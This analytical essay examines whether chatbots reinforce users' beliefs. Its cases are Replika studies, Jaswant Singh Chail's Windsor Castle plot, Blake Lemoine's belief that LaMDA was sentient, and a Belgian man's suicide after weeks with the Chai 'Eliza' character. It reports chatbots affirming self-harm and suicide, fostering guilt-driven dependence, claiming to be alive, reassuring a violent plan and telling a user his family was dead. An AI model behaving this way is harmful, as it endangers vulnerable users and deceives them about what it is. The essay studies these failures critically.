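The earliest studies cover the years when Replika relied on scripts and retrieval, and the experiences they report are mostly favourable. *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* (Ta, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) collected 4,434 reviews of Replika from Google's app store and analysed the 1,854 that mentioned some form of support. Of these, 77 percent described companionship and 45 percent described emotional support, such as compliments or the freedom to say anything without fear of judgement. One reviewer enjoyed being told she was pretty after sending Replika a photograph. Another wrote that it "nearly always has positive replies". About 5 percent described something unpleasant, usually a message that was nonsensical or uncomfortably human.

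Those percentages leave out everyone whose review mentioned no support. Ta and colleagues also asked open questions of 66 users, recruited through social media in spring 2019, and 35 percent said Replika had made no difference to them or that they weren't sure. The researchers noticed that knowing Replika wasn't human seemed to make people trust it more, because a program wouldn't judge them. Weizenbaum's secretary may have felt something similar.

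Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021), in *My Chatbot Companion*, interviewed 18 people who had become friends with a Replika. The relationships usually began with curiosity and small talk. As people came to trust the chatbot, they told it more, which strengthened the relationship. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found the same gradual growth, though it varied considerably between people. Both studies describe a cycle that deepens attachment, and a person can go through it many times without becoming more confident in a false belief.

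*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in late 2021. The researchers emailed a random selection of Replika users and collected answers from 1,006 adult students who had used the app for over a month. On a standard questionnaire, 90 percent scored as lonely, and 43 percent as severely or very severely lonely. Half used Replika as a friend or companion. Nearly a quarter described changes in how they acted or thought, such as handling stress better, while 37 percent reported no benefit.

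Without being asked, thirty students, 3 percent of the sample, said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. There is no reason to think they were insincere, but their reports can't show what would have happened without Replika. People who disliked the app and left within a month could not take part, and the study had no comparison group of non-users. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites the 3 percent alongside the less comforting finding that none of 29 commercially available chatbots gave an adequate response to a crisis.

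Maples and colleagues also looked at whether Replika was replacing human company. Outside the group of thirty, 23 percent of students said it encouraged their relationships with people, 8 percent said it displaced them, and most didn't mention either effect.

### Dependence

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found much more harm, partly because they looked where harm was likely. They searched Reddit's Replika forum for words related to mental health, such as "lonely", "depression" and "suicide", and analysed 582 relevant posts from 500 accounts, written between June 2017 and April 2021. Of these posts, 218 described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones, with some describing both. Because the posts were selected this way, the figures can't show how common either kind of experience was among Replika's users as a whole.

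The posts are better evidence of how the harm came about. Laestadius and colleagues call the pattern emotional dependence, a term from research on human couples for an excessive attachment that continues even though it hurts. It differed from ordinary overuse of an app because people believed Replika needed them. It told them it was lonely and missed them. One user pictured the Replika waiting by the phone and felt guilty. Another told a Replika about plans to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

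Many of these people had been lonely before they installed the app, and several who had been suicidal credited it with helping them. Users valued its constant availability, but Laestadius told Scientific American that being able to have one's feelings validated around the clock carries "an incredible risk of dependency".

Some replies were dangerous. One user asked whether to cut themselves with a razor, and Replika answered yes. Another asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, and Replika answered, "it would, yes". Both replies affirm what the user asked about, and this same behaviour makes a chatbot risky for someone with a false belief. Training on approval does not explain these replies well. A few people found such answers funny, but others were distraught and had good reason to press thumbs down. Some of the posts also come from years when most replies were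 scripts or stored text. The more likely cause is that "yes" fits after almost any yes-or-no question, so a system that ranks replies by fit will often produce it.

Fortune (2022) relayed users' reports that Replika chatbots took on their interests and manner of speaking until the bots seemed to "become you". The resemblance could be painful for people with depression. One wrote on Reddit that they felt extreme guilt for having "raised" a depressed Replika but could not bring themselves to delete it because it was their best friend.

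### What users took Replika to be

Unlike ELIZA, Replika sometimes claimed to be alive. Laestadius and colleagues found posts in which it called itself "real" and "alive", or answered "I might be" when a user asked whether it was sentient. They think the company left the matter vague on purpose. Some users wrote that they forgot they were talking to software, and others asked the forum, apparently in earnest, whether Replika could feel. In 2022 the company told Reuters that some users believed their Replika was conscious.

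Most people's views were less settled than that. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, 90 percent of the students described Replika as human-like, 81 percent as an intelligence and 62 percent as software, so at least half must have called it both human-like and software. Only 14 percent held a single view of what it was. One Reddit user wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them really loved each other.

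This is attribution of mind, and in most cases there is no sign of delusion. Someone who calls a chatbot human-like may be describing how it writes. Even the users who thought Replika might be conscious had a reason to wonder, because it had told them it was. In those cases, the chatbot did reinforce a belief about itself. The claim could have come from a script, from a model imitating people (who do say that they are real), or from users upvoting the answer they hoped for. The posts don't show which, and the company has published no vote counts for the replies in which Replika claimed to be alive.

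### The removal of erotic roleplay

In the first of her two interviews on the podcast, Kuyda estimated that about 40 percent of Replika's users wanted a romantic partner. In the second, a week later, she explained that many of them were furious because the company had begun to filter sexual content and meant to keep conversations at the level of a PG-13 film.

By her account, the company never planned the feature. Users discovered that generative models could produce sexual text, and her first reaction, around 2018, was to forbid it. She relented after hearing from people who were disabled, recently bereaved or unhappily married. By 2023 the product had gone from mostly scripted to 90 percent generative, and she no longer believed she could keep unfiltered models safe. She said nobody had pressured her.

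Users disputed part of this. According to EncycloReader, they pointed out that Replika's advertising had been sexually suggestive. There is also some evidence that the chatbot raised the subject itself. Maples and colleagues write that in late 2021 the developers had not programmed Replika to initiate intimate relationships. But on December 9, 2021, a week after Jaswant Singh Chail joined, his Replika asked how he felt about roleplay and suggested romantic roleplay. A generative model can produce an invitation that no one programmed, so both can be true.

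Labenz asked Kuyda whether feedback data from erotic use was changing how the model behaved with other people. She talked about the difficulty of serving grandmothers and people looking for sex with the same app, which didn't answer his question.

The company said 5 percent of conversations were explicit. In May 2023 it restored explicit chat for people who had joined before February. Kuyda recalled a nearly equal outcry earlier, when the company stopped letting users choose a profile picture. Laestadius and colleagues found the worst distress in their sample in late 2020, when the company moved several free features into a paid subscription. One person cried themselves to sleep over losing the only friend who would never leave. Another accused the developers of "lobotomizing" the friends of lonely people.

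These users had become attached to a particular character, which an update could take away overnight. They did not need to be mistaken about what Replika was to feel this attachment. They knew that a company controlled it, which is why they were angry with the company.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

Shortly after eight on Christmas morning 2021, a police officer met Chail, a 19-year-old man in a metal mask, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. His crossbow was loaded and the safety catch was off. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act of 1842. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) is the fullest public account of the case.

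Chail had his plan months before he joined Replika. He told a psychiatrist that he had formed it in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in part to get near the royal family. By about April he had started to believe that he was a Sith Lord, a kind of villain in *Star Wars*. In September he was searching for details of the royal family's Christmas, and on November 9 he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika on December 2 and named his companion Sarai. He was arrested 23 days later. Since childhood he had seen or heard three men and a woman whom he called angels, and he came to believe that the woman was Sarai.

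Hilliard reports that Sarai reassured Chail about his plan but also objected to his dying. On December 11 Chail wrote that he would probably die in achieving his purpose, and Sarai answered that his purpose was to live. On December 13 he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai replied that it did not think so. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. He booked a train to Windsor the same day. On December 24 he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

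The model in Fedorenko's slides took only the last few messages as input, so one would expect its replies to be this inconsistent. By the time Chail asked about attacking early, that input would no longer have included the message telling him to live. The model was in use by February 2022, and Chail's Replika may well have run on it, although descriptions of the app from the period also mention GPT-3. If Chail's Replika did run on the model in the slides, Sarai's reassurance came from a model trained on upvoted replies, and the case can't serve as an example of a chatbot that reinforced a belief without such training.

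The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but those on both sides thought the app might have played a role. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, for the prosecution, did not accept that Chail had been psychotic and believed he could still tell he was talking to an AI, but thought its supportive programming may have served to "bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions. Dr Hafferty emphasised Chail's emotional and sexual relationship with Sarai, whom he continued to describe as real for months afterwards.

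Hilliard made no finding that the chatbot had caused or contributed to the crime. He held that the idea of killing the Queen was not a product of mental illness, since Chail had conceived it before he became psychotic. The earliest likely date for the start of his psychosis was September 2021, and two of the psychiatrists thought he was already psychotic then, more than two months before he used the app.

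The judge did find that Chail had a delusional belief that he was communicating through Replika with an angel, whom he would join after death. On December 18 Chail suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". He asked whether its love had ever been real, and the next day Sarai said that their love was real. Chail had tested his belief and received a correct answer, then the one he wanted. Hilliard accepted Dr Hafferty's view that Chail did not take in the results of such tests. This is user selection, and the app made it easy by giving a different answer a day later. Chail told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive for what he did.

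Chail also credited Sarai with stopping him. He told police two months after his arrest that, while hiding in the castle grounds, he had remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and had walked up to the officer for that reason. Hilliard accepted this. That reply, which had contradicted Chail, had the clearest effect of any of Sarai's replies on what he did.

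## What led Blake Lemoine to conclude that LaMDA was sentient?

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that LaMDA, a chatbot system the company was testing internally, was a person. He knew roughly how language models work and never doubted that he was talking to one. Google's published method for LaMDA relied on paid raters, who judged the quality of replies in other people's conversations. It doesn't mention votes from ordinary users, whereas Replika's users had voted on its replies for years.

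### How LaMDA chose a reply

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described their method in *LaMDA*, five months before Lemoine went public. They trained a base model of up to 137 billion weights to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web pages. The pretrained model already wrote 16 candidate replies and showed the one with the best score for probability and length, with no human opinion involved.

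Google then hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA. Other crowdworkers judged whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible reply makes sense and doesn't contradict anything earlier in the conversation. A specific reply is particular to what the user said. If a user writes "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" isn't specific because it would fit almost anywhere, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" is. An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention, or is witty, insightful or unexpected. Five people rated each reply, and at least three had to agree that it had a quality for it to count. In another 8,000 conversations, raters marked replies that broke safety rules on things like violence, slurs and medical advice.

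The engineers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings, so that one network both wrote the replies and scored them. It wrote several candidates, dropped any with a predicted safety score below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability of a yes from the raters. A perfect reply scores 5. Thoppilan and colleagues give the figure of 16 candidates only for the pretrained model, so the fine-tuned one may have used a different number.

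The engineers also used the scores to improve the drafts. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate those. Another round of fine-tuning taught it to check factual claims with a calculator, a translator and a search system.

### Judging quality without asking for agreement

LaMDA's published training method includes no reinforcement learning, so it isn't RLHF. However, the ranking step was a form of best-of-N selection, and the fine-tuning on 800,000 selected turns was preference training in the broad sense, because people's ratings had indirectly determined which dialogues the model imitated. LaMDA therefore isn't evidence of how a chatbot behaves when human judgement plays no part.

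But the raters were judging quality, and nobody asked them whether a reply agreed with the user. Thoppilan and colleagues write that they wanted to maximise interestingness separately from LaMDA's ability to keep the user talking. Some raters may have found agreeable replies more sensible (the good reply about Eurovision does agree with the user), but this probably pushed LaMDA towards agreement less than votes from users would have.

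The ranking could favour claims of sentience for other reasons. Suppose a user asks LaMDA what it is afraid of, and it drafts two replies. One says that a language model has no fears, and the other says that it is afraid of being turned off. Both score 0.9 for sense and 0.8 for specificity, but the claim of fear scores 0.7 for interest and the denial 0.2 (all invented figures). Sense counts triple, so the claim of fear wins by 4.2 to 3.7. If LaMDA has already called itself a person, the denial also contradicts an earlier reply and loses marks for sense. The ranking would therefore tend to keep LaMDA in a role once it had taken one up.

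The safeguards did little to prevent such claims. The published safety rules don't forbid a chatbot from saying that it has feelings. The crowdworkers who taught LaMDA to check facts also skipped statements about the persona it was improvising. The LaMDA paper gives "I baked three cakes last week" as an example of a claim that needs no checking, and LaMDA's statement to Lemoine that it meditated every day is similar.

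In Mind Matters News' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), Lemoine described a different system from the published one. He told the host, Robert Marks, that LaMDA's training never stopped, and that Google had put all its AI, including the route-finding in Maps, behind a single language model. If LaMDA did learn continuously, users' reactions could have affected its weights. Thoppilan and colleagues describe nothing like this, though they call their method a recipe for making "LaMDAs" and not the final version. Lemoine also said that Google's engineers changed the training in response to reports from testers like him, which would be a form of feedback, though about bias and safety. The published method is therefore a good but uncertain guide to the system he used. He may have got part of his account from the chatbot, which told him that it was learning more every day.

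### What Lemoine brought to the conversations

Lemoine began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021, according to the Washington Post article that made the case public, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). He worked in Google's Responsible AI group and had signed up to test whether LaMDA used discriminatory or hateful language.

Lemoine told Marks that he tested LaMDA for bias by having it continue a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then changing the man's age or ethnicity and comparing the endings. He also asked it to play a religious official in different places and say what its religion was. For Israel, where any single answer would show some bias, LaMDA chose the Jedi order. Lemoine thought it was using humour to escape a question that made it uncomfortable. But jokes about Jedi are common online, so a model imitating online text could produce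 one without any discomfort. Lemoine had read a motive into the answer, much as Garfinkel's students had read advice into random answers.

Tiku writes that Lemoine noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood when he asked it about religion, and decided to press it. He told NPR that he had continued the conversations for his own edification, until "one day it told me it had a soul" (Michigan Public, *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul*, 2022). LaMDA also said that it meditated and wanted to study with the Dalai Lama.

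Another exchange concerned Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence unless doing so would harm a human or disobey an order. Lemoine thought this law made robots into slaves. LaMDA responded with a question about how a butler differs from a slave. When he said that a butler gets paid, it replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. He told Tiku that this apparent awareness of its own needs was what led him "down the rabbit hole".

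Lemoine had thought about such questions long before he worked with LaMDA. He grew up in a conservative Christian family on a Louisiana farm, read Asimov and Robert Heinlein, and later studied the occult. *The Gospel according to LaMDA* (Hall, 2022) describes him as a priest in a small religious organisation called the Cult of Our Lady Magdalene. "Who am I to tell God where souls can be put?" he asked NPR. His background does not make his conclusion wrong, but it helps explain why he went from testing for bias to asking about souls, and why he did not dismiss LaMDA's answer.

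Lemoine told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. His well-known interview with LaMDA was part of his effort to convince others. It dates from late March 2022, months after he started the tests, so it is poor evidence of how he came to his belief. His earlier conversations with LaMDA would be better evidence, but we know about them mainly from his own descriptions.

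### The prompt, the continuation and the editing

LaMDA opens the interview by introducing itself as a friendly and helpful language model. Lemoine invites it to work on a project about itself, which he plans to share with other engineers. He then tells it he assumes "you would like more people at Google to know that you're sentient" and asks if this is true. LaMDA replies "Absolutely" and adds that it is a person.

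Lemoine assumes in his question that LaMDA is sentient and asks only whether it wants people to know. To deny being sentient, a model would have to reject the premise. Later he asks what they could talk about to "show off your version of sentience", and he tells LaMDA that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that it is a person.

Lemoine also asked LaMDA sceptical questions. He wondered whether he was projecting, and pointed out that LaMDA often described things it couldn't have done, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA answered that it was trying to empathise. When he asked how he could tell that its feelings were real, it told him to look in its code for the variables that kept track of them. He replied that the network had billions of weights and nobody knew how to find any that corresponded to feelings. These were good questions, but he was asking the system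 whose reliability was in doubt.

LaMDA contributed to Lemoine's conclusion by following the lead of each question. When asked whether it got lonely, it said that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone. When next asked about feelings that humans don't have, it said it had never been lonely in the human way, because it didn't experience that separation from others. Each answer fits its question, but the two are hard to reconcile. Later, Lemoine's unnamed collaborator compared LaMDA to Johnny 5, a film robot who comes to life when lightning strikes him and finds friends who recognise that he is conscious. LaMDA asked whether Johnny 5 was an AI too, and soon said that it needed more of Johnny 5's friends.

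The writer Max Read argued that Lemoine and LaMDA were following the same script and writing a science-fiction story together. He pointed out that there are probably thousands of stories in which a computer describes becoming conscious, but not many in which someone asks it whether it is sentient and it says no. Read's explanation doesn't require LaMDA to have been trained to please people. It would also cover the times LaMDA brought up its rights without a leading question, since a fictional machine that talks about religion may well go on to talk about its rights.

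Editing then made the interview more persuasive. Lemoine explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the internal document he shared with Google executives in April, that the interview combined four conversations he had with LaMDA on March 28 and five his collaborator had on March 30. They removed tangents to make it a readable length, sometimes reordered the exchanges, and rewrote some of their own prompts. Where prompts such as "continue" had separated LaMDA's replies, they sometimes joined the replies into one. They did not otherwise change LaMDA's words.

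The two interviewers apparently talked to LaMDA on different days, but the published text reads like a single three-way conversation. Readers therefore see a character that stays coherent for much longer than it had to in any one conversation. They also can't see what LaMDA said about its personhood in the parts the interviewers cut. This careful editing was a form of user selection, and it influenced readers more than it influenced Lemoine, who already believed LaMDA was sentient.

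The editing also complicates the criticism of Lemoine's questions. Eighteen prompts are marked "edited", including the one that assumes LaMDA is sentient, so the original wording may have been either more or less leading. The question about feelings that humans lack is also marked, so LaMDA's two answers about loneliness may come from different conversations.

The internal document explained the editing to Lemoine's colleagues and linked to the complete conversations. The version that Lemoine (2022) put online in June has only a short note, which mentions the separate sessions and the edited prompts but not the reordering or the joined replies.

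### The reporter's question

In early June Lemoine invited Tiku to try LaMDA for herself. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no and called itself an "AI-powered dialog agent".

Lemoine told her that LaMDA had been saying what she wanted to hear. He said it thought she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. On her second attempt she followed his advice on phrasing her messages, and the conversation became fluent. She doesn't report that LaMDA then claimed to be a person. When she asked for bold ideas about climate change, it suggested public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and using reusable bags.

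Lemoine's explanation that LaMDA denied being a person because of how Tiku treated it is plausible, but it undermines his own evidence. LaMDA may also have claimed to be a person because of how Lemoine treated it, so he can't accept that claim as testimony while dismissing the denial as an attempt to please.

Lemoine has a possible reply, because he distinguishes LaMDA, the system that generates chatbots, from the persona a user meets in a particular conversation. His internal document notes that these personas can differ between conversations, so perhaps Tiku met one that wasn't a person. But then the claim to be a person also came from a persona, and is little evidence about the system behind it.

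LaMDA probably gave sycophantic, untrue answers to Tiku if Lemoine was right about it, or to Lemoine if his critics were right. Yet its published training never rewarded agreement as such. This evidence is only suggestive, because Tiku and Lemoine asked different questions and may have been using different models. Tiku's neutral question may simply have left LaMDA in its default role, since the greeting at the start of Lemoine's interview also describes it as a language model for dialogue.

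### Squirrels and mountains

Janelle Shane, who experiments with AI on her blog, AI Weirdness, responded to the controversy by interviewing OpenAI's GPT-3 as a squirrel. For *Interview with a squirrel*, she wrote a reporter's questions and an introduction saying that the AI was secretly a squirrel, and GPT-3 generated the answers. In them, the squirrel loved running, jumping and eating, and invited anyone who doubted that it was a squirrel to come and see. In other interviews, GPT-3 played a tyrannosaurus, a Magic 8 Ball and the Chicago River. Asked how it could be both an AI and a river, it answered that it lived in a virtual world where it had been programmed to be the river.

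She admits that her questions were leading, but she thinks interviews with supposedly conscious AIs lead the model in the same way. The squirrel interview shows that a model will describe an inner life fluently whether or not the description is true, so the description alone is very weak evidence. The interview doesn't prove that GPT-3 has no experiences, since a human actor could also play a squirrel.

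Shane doesn't name the version of GPT-3 she used. OpenAI had made models trained on human feedback its default that January, so her interviews may not show what a base model does. Thoppilan and colleagues did test a base model. They began a conversation with one line in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest, and crowdworkers then chatted with it. When asked why people climb Everest, LaMDA answered in character that it represented a very high achievement. Other crowdworkers judged 91 percent of the fine-tuned model's messages to be consistent with the role, compared with 85 percent for the base model, which had not been trained on human ratings.

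LaMDA could therefore sustain a false identity almost as well before it was fine-tuned on rated replies as after. Fine-tuning improved helpfulness much more, raising the share of the mountain's messages that were helpful from 18 to 65 percent. Probably none of the crowdworkers believed they were talking to a mountain, so the experiment shows only that imitation can produce such replies. Whether someone believes them depends on how plausible the role is, and a sentient AI is a far more plausible role for a chatbot than a mountain.

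### Lemoine's case and the replies

Lemoine's main argument comes from Alan Turing. He told Marks that if people can't reliably tell a program from a human, they must either accept that it is conscious, as they do with one another, or admit that they don't know whether anyone else is conscious. He wanted Google to run a proper test. Judges would first try to spot which of two people was pretending, for instance, to come from the United States. A program would then take the pretender's place, with everything else unchanged.

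That would have been a better experiment than his interview, but it would not have settled the matter. We have reasons besides conversation to think other people are conscious, such as their having brains like ours. LaMDA's engineers trained it to reproduce human conversation, so we should expect it to talk like a conscious being whether or not it is one. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 passed for human far more often when instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. If passing such a test established consciousness, a few paragraphs of instructions could make the same model conscious. Lemoine might accept this, given his view of personas, but most people would take it as a reason to doubt that the test detects consciousness.

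Lemoine's request for research was more modest than his claim that LaMDA was sentient, and harder to dismiss. The internal document states that nobody can say definitively whether LaMDA is sentient, and it cites the philosopher John Searle's remark that the field has no formal theory yet. Lemoine also argued that the public should have a say in what kinds of intelligent entities companies build, which doesn't depend on LaMDA being one.

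Lemoine complained that Google had rejected his claim on faith. In a post quoted by AI and Faith, he wrote that his manager did not believe programs could be people and never would. If that was her position, his complaint was fair, because a view that no evidence could change isn't a scientific finding. But his own method, which he described to Tiku as "I know a person when I talk to it," was no easier to test.

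Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". He said that such systems imitate exchanges found in millions of sentences and can riff on any fantastical topic. Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that no one else had claimed it appeared to be alive. This suggests that Lemoine's conclusion depended a lot on who was questioning LaMDA and how. However, Google had a stake in whether LaMDA was considered sentient, and it didn't say how many of the others had asked LaMDA about souls.

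Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two people who looked into Lemoine's claim and dismissed it, had himself been impressed by LaMDA. He wrote in the Economist that he increasingly felt he was "talking to something intelligent". The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu quote an exchange in which he asked LaMDA how he could know it wasn't a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The reply was that he would have to take its word for it, and that he couldn't prove he wasn't one either. So a user could be impressed by similar replies without concluding, as Lemoine did, that LaMDA was sentient.

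Outside experts overwhelmingly sided with Google. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. The linguist Emily Bender told Tiku that people had built machines that generate words mindlessly but hadn't learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared Lemoine's experience to seeing a face in the moon. Bender's and Marcus's remarks explain how someone could believe in a mind that wasn't there, but they don't prove that LaMDA lacked one. Marcus went further and wrote that LaMDA and GPT-3 were not "remotely intelligent". That would be hard to maintain about their successors, though a system can be intelligent without being sentient.

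### A contested belief

Nobody diagnosed Lemoine with a delusion, and no court found that he had one. Guterl met him that summer and wrote in *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* (2022) that he did not seem disconnected from reality. Lemoine attributed a mind to LaMDA as a considered position, and he gave reasons that others could examine. Most experts think he was wrong, but they have no agreed test that would demonstrate it.

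The case still bears on whether a chatbot needs training on approval to reinforce a belief. Lemoine said that LaMDA's replies helped convince him. The surviving stories about ELIZA don't show that its replies had this effect. If the published method describes the system he used, LaMDA was trained without RLHF or a reward for pleasing its users. Human ratings of quality did influence its replies, however, and the belief they strengthened was about the chatbot itself. LaMDA is therefore fairly good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce beliefs about itself without RLHF, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for false beliefs about the rest of the world.

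Lemoine acted on his belief, introducing LaMDA to a lawyer and speaking to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The company put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him that summer. He had also become attached to LaMDA. Just before he lost access, he wrote to about 200 colleagues that it was "a sweet kid" and asked them to take care of it while he was away. In a later blog post, he told LaMDA that he missed it and hoped they would talk again soon.

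## What happened in the Belgian suicide, and was the Chai chatbot free of approval training?

Google paid people to rate LaMDA's replies. Chai Research, the small Californian company behind the Chai app, instead learned from its users by recording whether they kept chatting and whether they asked for a different reply. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, one of the app's characters. Eliza is often described as an open-source language model without RLHF. If that were right, the case would come closer than the other three to showing that a chatbot can reinforce a dangerous belief without any training on approval.

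### Two years of worry

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023) is the main source for most accounts of the case. The newspaper called the man Pierre and his widow Claire to protect their two young children. The couple were in their thirties. Pierre was a health researcher who had started a doctorate with his employer's encouragement, but put it aside when his latest publication disappointed him.

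About two years before the article appeared, he began reading everything he could find about climate change. Claire said it became an obsession. He withdrew from his family and told her he no longer saw any human solution to global warming, only a technological one. He placed all his hopes in artificial intelligence. He also became very religious. About a year before he died, Claire persuaded him to go to a hospital emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe anything.

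Pierre was anxious, isolated and devout before he opened the app. La Libre writes that he became convinced through Eliza that AI would save the planet, but by Claire's account in the same article, he seems to have had that hope already. If she is right, the chatbot didn't give him the idea. His new belief seems to have been that this particular chatbot could save the planet, and that his own death might be part of the bargain.

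### Six weeks with Eliza

Pierre told Claire that Eliza was a chatbot made by an American start-up and told her not to worry. Soon he was typing to it morning and evening. Claire compared it to a drug. She learned what he and the chatbot had discussed only after his death, when the family found the conversations saved on his computer and phone.

La Libre's reporters read the conversations and found that the chatbot went along with Pierre's reasoning almost every time. It never contradicted him, and it seemed to push him further into his worries. They thought it behaved as if it had been programmed to reinforce users' convictions and moods.

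However, Eliza also made claims of its own. The conversations began fairly rationally, with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Later, when Pierre worried about his wife and children, Eliza told him that they were dead. It said it felt that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and it promised that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Nothing in the published extracts suggests that Pierre had said any of this first. A program that only agreed with him would not have told him that his living family was dead, so sycophancy can't be the whole explanation.

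According to Claire, the conversations turned mystical, and Pierre himself raised the idea of sacrificing his life if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity. La Libre wrote that Eliza did nothing to stop him. The last exchange, which the newspaper printed, supports this, since the chatbot took his wish to die for granted and carried on talking. This is premise endorsement, and it was far more dangerous here than when the premise is a false statement about the neighbours. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) went further than La Libre, reporting that Eliza seemed to encourage the sacrifice, and Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reported that it encouraged him to kill himself. Those descriptions may be fair, but both outlets relied on La Libre's reading of the conversations.

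Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School, knew the exchanges too. She had put the family in touch with the newspaper and sat in on the interview with Claire. She told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that the early exchanges were ordinary. She became suspicious when exclamation marks and remarks like "Work sucks" appeared, which seemed too human. She concluded that somebody was amusing himself at Pierre's expense through the chatbot.

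Her evidence for that is thin. She had herself found that the people who made characters for the app could not type replies in real time, though she believed they could load in dialogue from human conversations. A language model trained on fiction can write "Work sucks" without such dialogue. Her claim about personality was better supported. A character's maker could describe it as jealous, controlling or loving, and the model would write accordingly. Vice found that the app's default character was named Eliza, and that a search also turned up several user-made characters with the same name. No account makes clear which of them Pierre talked to or what its instructions were. If they called for jealousy, the remark about loving Eliza more than Claire would be ordinary role-play, though Pierre didn't take it that way.

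### Would he have lived without it?

Claire was certain that Pierre would have lived without the chatbot, and La Libre reports that the psychiatrist he saw from time to time felt the same. Both knew him, so their opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's, but neither could check what would have happened in different circumstances. Pierre had been getting worse for two years, and he talked to the chatbot for the last six weeks. It may have made a survivable crisis fatal, but he may also have turned to it so intensely because the crisis was already deepening.

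In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023), Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, explained why his newsroom had held back. He wrote that VRT and the magazine Knack had known about the case for weeks before La Libre published it. VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he was taking medication that could affect his behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational, and VRT never interviewed Claire. A grieving family's refusal is understandable, but the three psychiatrists in Chail's case addressed these same questions, and for Pierre the public has almost no answers. De Standaard mentions a history of unspecified psychological difficulties and refers to his "delusions", but nobody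 has published a diagnosis.

Verheyden pointed out that La Libre had printed only a very small part of six weeks of conversation. Pierre may also have filtered the conversation himself before reporters saw it. Chai's app had a retry button that replaced a reply with a new one. In an undated blog post about its training methods, Chai Research reported that users retried around 20 percent of replies and edited another 3 percent. There is no evidence that Pierre did this. If he did, and the app saved only the versions he kept, replies that contradicted him could be missing from the record, and the claim that the chatbot "never contradicted him" might not be true of everything the model wrote.

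Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, met the man's family the week before the story came out, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*. In La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he called for clearly identifying who was responsible for what, and announced a working group to propose changes to the European Union's draft AI Act. No inquest or court ruling on the death seems to have followed, and no regulator appears to have published a finding on what the chatbot contributed.

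### Where the common description comes from

Early reports misidentified the technology behind Eliza. La Libre's introduction said the chatbot used ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times attributed it to OpenAI but corrected itself the next day. The model was derived from GPT-J, EleutherAI's open-source alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3, as Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reported.

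The correction established only that Chai had started from GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights. The company's founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rialan, told Vice that they had fine-tuned the model over several iterations and applied RLHF. Rialan didn't want EleutherAI to take the blame, and said that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. But because GPT-J is a base model, it's easy to see how readers concluded that Pierre had been talking to a model without the preference training that ChatGPT had received.

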